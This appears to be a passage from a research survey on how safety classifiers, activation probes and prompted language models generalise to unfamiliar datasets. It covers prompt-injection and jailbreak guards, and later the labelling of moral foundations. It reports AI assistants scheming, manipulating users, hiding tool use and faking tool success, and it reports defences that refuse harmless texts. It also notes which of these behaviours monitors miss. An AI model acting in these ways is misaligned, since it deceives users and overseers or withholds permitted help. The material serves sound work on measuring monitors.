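Fomin trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin recorded the 4,096 activations in the final layer at the end of each user message and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight. Fomin tested the probes by ordinary cross-validation and by holding out each dataset in turn.

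| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A partial test of Llama-3.3-70B gave a held-out AUC of 0.910, about the same as the 8B model's. The nearly perfect cross-validated scores are only slightly above the 0.97 that source recognition alone could achieve.

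The pooled held-out AUC may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because it combines scores from a different probe for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Computing the AUC within each dataset avoids this problem. Across the six mixed datasets, this AUC ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, where the probe did only moderately better than chance.

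Six datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources:

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
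| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts, so a difference in difficulty could account for part of each gap. When Enron was missing from training, the probe flagged 17% of the harmless Enron emails as malicious. Most of the other emails in the collection come from datasets of planted instructions, so the probe may have learned to treat an email's format as a sign of attack.

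Cross-validation also poorly predicts which new datasets a probe will struggle with. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when each was held out, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 91% of those in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, the same probe caught 99%, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

Even leave-one-dataset-out testing can overstate how well a classifier generalizes if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

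### The retention measure

To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and defined the retention of feature *j* as

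r_j = min_i [ w_j(−i) / w_j ],

where w_j is the feature's weight in the probe trained on everything and w_j(−i) its weight when dataset *i* is missing. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset matters much to the weight, and a negative value means that its sign flips when some dataset is removed.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

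Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so simply comparing the two classes would have made them look useful. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

A feature can have low retention and still be relevant to harm. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts and supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts, so a feature that correctly detects requests for a password would also lose much of its weight without Mosscap. A probe can also shift weight between correlated features when its training data change.

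Removing all 14 shortcuts only lowered the average held-out AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests.

### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin also tried seven ways of making the probes rely less on the source. One was domain-adversarial training, with the dataset as the domain.

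| Change | Effect on held-out performance, in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Erasing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse of its square root | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

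These effects appear to be measured in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is measured in AUC, so we cannot calculate how much of the gap each fix closed. But none of the fixes comes close to recovering the 17- to 25-point losses on individual datasets. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so better-tuned domain-adversarial training might help more.

The most informative failure came from erasing the directions (weighted combinations of activations) that identify the dataset, which lowered performance by 1.75 points. Erasing 16 random directions changed performance by only 0.02 points on average, which suggests that the probe needs some of the information that identifies the source. The effects on individual datasets were much larger. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of malicious emails and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and for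 safety partly overlap, much as topic overlaps with moral content in tweets.

### Comparing the probe with existing guards

Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two guard models from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. To make the comparison fair, the probe's cut-off in the table is set so that its false-alarm rate on harmless datasets matches each guard's. Each figure is the percentage of malicious prompts caught in a dataset held out of the probe's training.

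| Kind of prompt | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, same false-alarm rate (3.0%) | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, same false-alarm rate (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4 | 63.9 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect injections | 27.4 | 60.4 | 37.3 | 20.5 |
| Password extraction | 15.2 | 54.1 | 100.0 | 11.5 |

Llama Guard is far better at catching harmful requests, its main purpose, but the probe is better at everything else. When the probe is held to Prompt Guard 2's much lower false-alarm rate, it loses on three of the four categories. An overall ranking therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark contains and how many false alarms a developer will accept.

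Fomin emphasises the probe's advantage on attacks against AI agents, a subject in which a security vendor has a commercial interest. But the datasets and Fomin's code are public, so others can check the comparison. None of these tests measures how well a classifier resists deliberate evasion.

### Guards trained on one safety dataset

Guard models that read the text itself also lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard called ARBITER to write out the strongest harmless and the strongest harmful interpretation of a prompt before choosing between them. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, the same researchers compressed this reasoning into a faster guard, LR-GUARD. They trained three versions, each on a different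 safety dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets. Each table cell gives the share of unsafe prompts caught, followed by the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 90% / 16% | 88% / 18% | 86% / 4% |
| WildGuardMix | 94% / 40% | 87% / 6% | 91% / 5% |
| ToxicChat | 72% / 12% | 63% / 7% | 85% / 1% |

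F1 can be misleading here. On ToxicChat, the version trained on AEGIS2.0 has an F1 of 71 and the version trained on ToxicChat itself has 84, although both catch about the same share of unsafe prompts. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, judging from the reported error rates, so the AEGIS2.0 version's higher false alarm rate (4.4% versus 1.4%) lowers its precision to 60%, compared with 83% for the other version.

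Other losses on held-out datasets are more serious. The version trained on ToxicChat misses 37% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuardMix, nearly three times the share missed by the version trained on WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix version wrongly flags 40% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, against 16% for the version trained on AEGIS2.0. Each comparison uses the same test prompts, so the difficulty of the prompts alone cannot explain the differences.

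The WildGuardMix version may wrongly flag harmless AEGIS2.0 prompts because the line between safe and unsafe differs between the two datasets, or because AEGIS2.0 contains harmless prompts on subjects that are mostly unsafe in WildGuardMix. Either explanation is more likely than a simple reaction to alarming words, since the same guard wrongly flags only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain such words.

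Off-the-shelf guards also perform poorly across varied datasets. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three of them on 13 safety datasets and found average accuracies of 58%, 68% and 69%. The guards missed between 46% and 59% of unsafe inputs on average, partly because some datasets contain injections instead of openly harmful content.

Faulkner and colleagues then trained other models to predict whether a guard's decision was correct, again holding out each dataset in turn. The best fine-tuned model was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than always trusting the guard. The worst was slightly less accurate than this baseline for two of the three guards. A model that checks a guard for errors can therefore have the same trouble with new datasets as the guard.

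*AgentDoG* (2026) found that existing guards judged the records of AI agents much less accurately than general-purpose language models did. The paper suggests this may be partly because the guards were trained on short conversations. Training data from a new source mainly improves performance on that source. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding safety policies from one benchmark raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed its scores on two others.

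### Kinds of harm that were missing from training

A guard can fail a held-out test even if its training data contained no source shortcut. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took prompts from a single dataset and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the answers for harm, and its scores determined whether each conversation was labelled safe or unsafe. Since all the prompts came from the same dataset, recognising the source would not have revealed the label.

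They trained a guard on these conversations and set its cut-off so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. They then tested it on seven kinds of bad behaviour held out of the training data.

| Behaviour of the AI assistant | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe answers | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 46.3% |
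| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding its use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, which includes the familiar unsafe answers. The average for the seven unseen kinds alone is 31.3%. The guard did best on controlling behaviour, which probably resembles the harmful answers in its training data. Its failure on insecure code is unsurprising, since nothing in training indicated that bad code should count as unsafe. Low scores like this one come from gaps in its training data, and rebalancing the existing sources would not fix them.

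More varied training data helped only in some cases. Feng and colleagues trained guards on the original data plus six of the new behaviours and tested them on the seventh. They compared the results with those of six separate guards, each trained with just one of the new behaviours, counting a case as caught if at least one of the six caught it. Training on all six behaviours together did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

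Combining the guard with detectors that flag any unfamiliar conversation raised the average for the seven unseen kinds to 39%, but the combination also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to one version's training data reduced its rate from 98% to 8%. This repair is effective if developers know which harmless subjects or languages are missing.

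### Probes trained on two datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show that a probe trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset can generalise badly. In-domain accuracy was above 98% in every combination they tried. A classifier that only counted words exceeded 95% on most of them, so the task required little understanding of harm.

One study tested probes on new data after training them on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful questions from another dataset. When the harmful questions came from ForbiddenQuestions, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 15% of AdvBench and 8% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe for the same language model was trained on many more datasets and caught 45% of the prompts in these two sets when both were held out. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on more varied sources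 helps considerably.

The form of the prompts probably explains much of the failure. AdvBench's requests are phrased as instructions, and the only instructions in the probes' training data were Alpaca's harmless ones. Wang and colleagues tested for such cues by replacing the harmful part of each prompt, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the edited prompts. When the researchers also reworded some of these harmless prompts to change their form, the probes correctly accepted 83–100% of them.

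In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that probes for deception also pick up spurious correlations and flag honest answers. Their best general-purpose probe raised AUC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They matched the probes after seeing the results, so the larger figure is an upper limit. Tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could reach it if they knew the type of deception in advance, but they would not know this when a new type appears.

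### False alarms on harmless prompts

XSTest, the best-known test for false alarms caused by harmful-sounding words, contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts, which include questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The best recent guards wrongly flag far fewer. ARBITER flags 4.8%, two prompts more than LR-GUARD.

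Success on XSTest does not guarantee success elsewhere. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guards on PHTest, another collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, and on six benchmarks that contain both safe and unsafe texts. Six of the guards show the range:

| Guard | PHTest prompts wrongly flagged | Average F1 on the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2% | 36 |
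| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 78 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12% | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20% | 83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23% | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72% | 70 |

ShieldGemma has a low rate of false alarms in these tests, but it also misses most unsafe texts. *TRACE* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which ShieldGemma models wrongly flag safe content much more often than they miss unsafe content. The two evaluations may have used different cut-offs or different instructions to the model.

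LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own guard, designed to avoid shortcuts. An ordinary guard can base its verdict on one phrase, such as "credit card details". LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the whole text *x* would be under each label:

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

LLaDA-Guard flags the text if *s* is above zero. On PHTest, it raises about half as many false alarms as WildGuard, with the same average F1. On XSTest, however, LLaDA-Guard has an F1 of 89 and WildGuard 95, so LLaDA-Guard's advantage depends on the test.

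#### Words that resemble an attack

Guards against prompt injection often react to words such as "ignore" and "override". In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such guards reject ordinary harmless prompts and how often they reject 113 harmless prompts that contain attack-like words. They then removed those words from the 113 prompts and tested the guards again.

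| Guard | Ordinary prompts rejected | Prompts with attack-like words rejected | Same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns measure the words' effect better because they compare the same prompts. The words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard's. For Lakera Guard they account for only 11 of 58 points, so something else about these prompts must trigger most of its rejections.

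Li and colleagues also argue that defences against injection generalise poorly to new topics. As evidence, they report that a defended language model answered 12.8% of questions correctly on three tests of science, maths and general knowledge, compared with 31.6% without the defence. They did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the defence may have harmed performance on every topic equally.

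That defence, StruQ, trains the language model itself to resist injections. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that StruQ led a model to refuse 70–71% of harmless texts with attack-like words, including documentation on how to "ignore" whitespace when comparing versions of a file. Li and colleagues measured only 12–15% for the same method. Both tests are small and their texts differ, so StruQ's usual rate is uncertain.

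#### Sensitive subjects

Ordinary performance tests can miss this problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), language models with either of two added defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. But on XSTest's harmless prompts, the undefended model refused 12%, and the defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

False refusals also vary by subject. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated new harmless questions close to the boundary of what models should answer. The models it tested refused 16.3% of the questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. These are refusals by the language models themselves, not by guards, but the pattern resembles the one in toxicity classifiers, which often flag harmless mentions of minority groups.

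Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). The ranking of models by false refusals was similar on OR-Bench, an established benchmark for the same problem (rank correlation 0.78), so the result does not seem to depend on one set of questions. A developer who reports only the share of harmful prompts refused could therefore mistake greater caution about a subject for better recognition of harm.

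## Do prompted large language models avoid the problem?

Instead of training a classifier, a researcher can give a general-purpose language model a post and the names or definitions of the moral foundations, then ask which foundations the post expresses. The model has not been fitted to the protest and storm posts in the running example, so it cannot have learned each event's fairness rate or the labellers' habits.

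Prompting removes one source of the link between topic and label. But protests and appeals to fairness also appear together in ordinary writing, and a model can learn that association during pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models represent the moral foundations internally without any explicit moral training, and warns that mostly English training text can skew their values. An association learned from general web text is probably weaker than one exaggerated by a data collector's filter, but it could still make a model more likely to label any protest post "fairness".

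The definition in the prompt may also matter less than it seems to. In the MoVa experiments, adding definitions of the five foundations to the prompt did not significantly improve results. The model evidently relied on what it already associated with words such as "care" and "authority". Definitions helped more with a less familiar theory, morality as cooperation, where the prompt that included them had the best F1 for four of seven categories. One explanation Chen and colleagues suggest is that models saw less data about that theory in pretraining.

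### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

Mformer beats a prompted model on the corpora it was trained on. Fu and Rizoiu report AUCs of 0.89 for Mformer and 0.77 for prompted GPT-4o-mini on the MFTC, 0.84 and 0.80 on Reddit comments, and 0.72 and 0.68 on news sentences. On the outside datasets described earlier, the prompted model matched or beat Mformer. Mformer's lead therefore depends on having trained on the same sources, though these scores don't show how much of the lead comes from topic rather than wording, label rates or annotators.

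A prompted model's accuracy can also change greatly between sources. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on texts that support, oppose or are unrelated to a given moral foundation. It classified 91% correctly in a set of edited machine-written paragraphs, but only 60% in a set adapted from a different collection of stories. They had not trained it on either set, so accuracy can differ by 31 points between sources even when the model was not fitted to either.

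Prompted models do not always outperform a small model trained on text from a different source than the test data. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared prompted models with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. They also tested DeBERTa out of domain, apparently by training it on tweets and testing it on Reddit comments, and vice versa. The table gives F1 averaged over the five moral foundations.

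| Model | MFTC tweets | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same corpus | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa, out of domain | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, longer prompt | 0.59 | 0.46 |

DeBERTa's figures probably overstate its performance somewhat. Its recall and miss rate don't add up to 100%, so Skórski and Landowska seem to have used a different cut-off for each measure, while the prompted models gave only a yes or no answer. Even so, the results don't support assuming that a prompted model will do better on a new source.

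The choice of model matters too. Fu and Rizoiu's other prompted model, Qwen-32B, had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.64 on the three large corpora. All the models in these labelling tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Missed moral content or false alarms?

Skórski and Landowska concluded in July 2025 that prompted models systematically miss moral content. A month later, in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), they concluded that the models miss far less of it than people do. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the MFTC. Each cell in the table below gives the share of positive tweets missed, followed by the share of other tweets wrongly flagged.

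| Foundation | DeBERTa, out of domain (July) | Claude Sonnet 4 (July) | Claude Sonnet 4 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 40% / 21% | 58% / 14% | 15% / 25% |
| Care | 26% / 25% | 25% / 34% | 7% / 36% |
| Fairness | 29% / 32% | 32% / 20% | 9% / 26% |
| Loyalty | 46% / 23% | 68% / 8% | 20% / 19% |
| Sanctity | 27% / 34% | 65% / 10% | 8% / 12% |

The prompts may have differed slightly, but the main change was in what counted as a correct answer. The July paper counted a foundation as present if any annotator marked it. By that rule, 22% of the tweets express sanctity, according to Chen and colleagues. The figure falls to about 7% if at least half of a tweet's annotators must choose the same virtue or vice. About two-thirds of the July paper's sanctity tweets therefore lacked that level of agreement. Claude missed about the same share of the paper's sanctity tweets, and these may be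 the ones that most annotators also considered unrelated to sanctity.

Under the July rule, Claude raised fewer false alarms than the out-of-domain DeBERTa for every foundation except care, but missed many more tweets about authority, loyalty and sanctity. A researcher comparing two events would need to know whether these error rates hold in both, but neither paper reports them by event.

### When the model helps to decide the right answer

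The August paper estimates the correct labels statistically, with a method that gives reliable annotators more influence. For a text with true label *k* and answers *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on,

P(*k* | answers) ∝ π_k × Πⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ),

where π_k is the overall frequency of label *k*, and θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ) is the probability that annotator *j* answers *y*ⱼ when the true label is *k*. The method estimates the true labels and the error rates together. This avoids choosing between "any annotator" and "at least half", but Skorski and Landowska entered each language model as one more annotator, so its answers helped to determine the labels that they used to judge it.

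Suppose that 20% of tweets truly express loyalty and that one of three people marks a particular tweet as doing so. Given the paper's average human error rates for loyalty, the three people's answers alone imply a 29% chance that the tweet expresses loyalty. That chance rises to 63% if Claude also marks the tweet and falls to 9% if it does not. Claude's answer therefore determines whether the tweet is more likely than not to express loyalty. Claude's influence should be greater in the news data, which average only 1.3 human annotations per passage.

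With this method, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19% of moral content, compared with 53% for people, and wrongly flagged 16% of other texts, compared with 10% for people. Labels from both the model and people count towards the estimated truth, but the model labelled the whole corpus, while each person labelled only part of it. Estimating the truth without the model's labels would be a fairer test.

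The models ranked lower on the simpler question of whether a text has any moral content. Claude ranked in the middle of the human annotators on tweets, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom on Reddit comments.

The method also uses one overall frequency for each label and one set of error rates for each annotator across a whole corpus. As a result, the same votes from the same annotators give the same answer for a #MeToo tweet and a hurricane tweet, even though degradation is far more common in the #MeToo tweets.

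Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts where the models found much more moral content than the annotators did. The expert agreed with the models in most cases, but one of the examples in the paper looks like a topic error. A Reddit user urges someone to report a stolen cat to the police, and Claude labels the comment "authority", with the explanation that it appeals to police authority. Advice to call the police doesn't necessarily express respect for authority, and none of the human annotators found any moral language in the comment.

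### Other biases in the model's judgements

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models weight care and fairness more heavily than people do, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity. The finding concerns the models' own verdicts on short scenarios, but if they leaned the same way when labelling, the problem would be worst for events such as disasters, where care is a common theme. Claude's false-alarm rate on the MFTC was indeed highest for care in both the July and the August tests.

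Taking a vote among several models may not remove a bias they share. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict on ethical questions about 88–89% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. The leading models agreed with one another 91% of the time. They also differed from people in the moral grounds they gave, and moral value labels are closer to a record of those grounds than of the verdict. Agreement varied by domain.

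### Prompt wording and refusals

Small changes to a prompt seem to matter little. When Chen and colleagues rephrased their instructions or reordered the foundations, AUC on the tweets changed by about 0.01. Asking about all five foundations in one prompt instead of five had a much larger effect, raising F1 on Reddit comments by 0.03 to 0.25.

But AUC cannot show whether a prompt makes the model flag moral and nonmoral text alike more often. Skórski and Landowska's longer prompt, which encouraged models to find more labels, cut the share of moral tweets that Claude Sonnet 4 missed from 15% to 6% but raised the share of nonmoral tweets it wrongly flagged from 33% to 60%. Two reasonable prompts could therefore produce very different estimates of how common moral language is. Researchers should settle on a prompt before looking at the results.

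Adding labelled examples to the prompt can reintroduce some of the topics and events in the corpus they come from. One example Chen and colleagues used is a tweet about people looting and scamming victims of Hurricane Sandy, labelled with care, fairness and sanctity. Such examples did not significantly improve results over the prompt without them, so there is little reason to risk including them.

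Commercial models can also refuse to label a text. In additional experiments for the August paper, Azure OpenAI rejected about 10% of the Twitter data for abusive or sexual language, including a racist tweet with an All Lives Matter hashtag. Such refusals are probably most common among the Davidson and #MeToo tweets, which would distort comparisons with the hurricane tweets. Refusals affected fewer than 1% of texts for the models in the main results.

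### Has the model already seen the test?

The MFTC, the Reddit corpus and the vignettes were public before developers trained these models. If a model memorised labelled examples, it would also have learned the corpus's link between topic and label, and the main argument for prompting would fail. The studies discussed here report no direct test for memorisation. GPT-4o-mini's AUC on the MFTC was 0.77, so it is unlikely to have memorised most of the labels.

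GPT-4o-mini's very high AUC on the vignettes is harder to interpret. It could reflect memorisation, but the vignettes are also unusually clear, which could make them easy to classify. Testing the model on newly written vignettes would show whether the score depends on having seen the originals.

### What labelling costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.07 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with their prompt, and Fu and Rizoiu repeat the figure. The unit must be wrong, because OpenAI's listed price at the time was $0.15 per million input tokens. The figure is plausible as a cost per 1,000 texts. At that rate, labelling a million posts would cost about $70, and labelling the 18 million tweets in the Baltimore study about $1,200. Claude Sonnet 4's input price was 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini.

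Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 examples cost an estimated $39, so the main expense in a large study is human labeling. Prompting requires no training labels, but a researcher still needs a few hundred labels from each event to measure and correct the model's errors.

### Results by topic

Of these labelling studies, only Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, report results by topic. They tested GPT-3, which is now several generations old, on the three groups of forums in the Reddit corpus, and compared it with RoBERTa classifiers that were each trained on one group and tested on the other two. The table gives F1 weighted by label frequency, and the last row is calculated from their label counts.

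| Model | Everyday life | US politics | French politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa, trained on everyday life | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, trained on US politics | 0.71 | – | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, trained on French politics | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |
| Always "nonmoral" | 0.48 | 0.50 | about 0.65 |

RoBERTa did better in five of the six comparisons on topics it had not trained on. On French politics, GPT-3 was only slightly better than labeling every comment nonmoral.

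GPT-3's performance also depended on the topic. Its F1 for care was 0.54 on everyday life, 0.32 on US politics and 0.20 on French politics. Care is rarer in the political comments, which lowers F1 by itself, but this explains only part of the drop. With the same miss and false-alarm rates as on everyday life, GPT-3's F1 would have been at least 0.38 on US politics and 0.28 on French politics. The RoBERTa classifiers were also much worse at detecting care in political comments, so the rest of the drop may be due to harder texts or less consistent labels rather than anything GPT-3 learned in pretraining.

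The same breakdown for the MFTC would be cheap. At Chen and colleagues' prices, labelling the whole corpus with GPT-4o-mini costs about $2.40, and Skorski and Landowska already have answers from several models that they could sort by event. For each of the seven parts, the comparison would need:

- a prompted model with one fixed prompt, and a classifier trained on the other six parts;
- the AUC, miss rate, false-alarm rate and refusal rate of each;
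- labels based on three randomly chosen annotators per tweet, so that tweets with five do not gain extra labels;
- a few hundred tweets relabelled by the same people in every part.

If the prompted model and the trained classifier both do badly on the same events, the texts or labels are probably hard. If only the trained classifier does badly, its training corpus is the more likely cause. If the prompted model wrongly flags fairness more often in tweets about protests than in tweets about the hurricane, even against the new labels, that would suggest it learned the association in pretraining. Replacing an event's name in those tweets would show whether the name triggers the label. Testing on an event that happened after the model's training data ended would rule out memorised labels.
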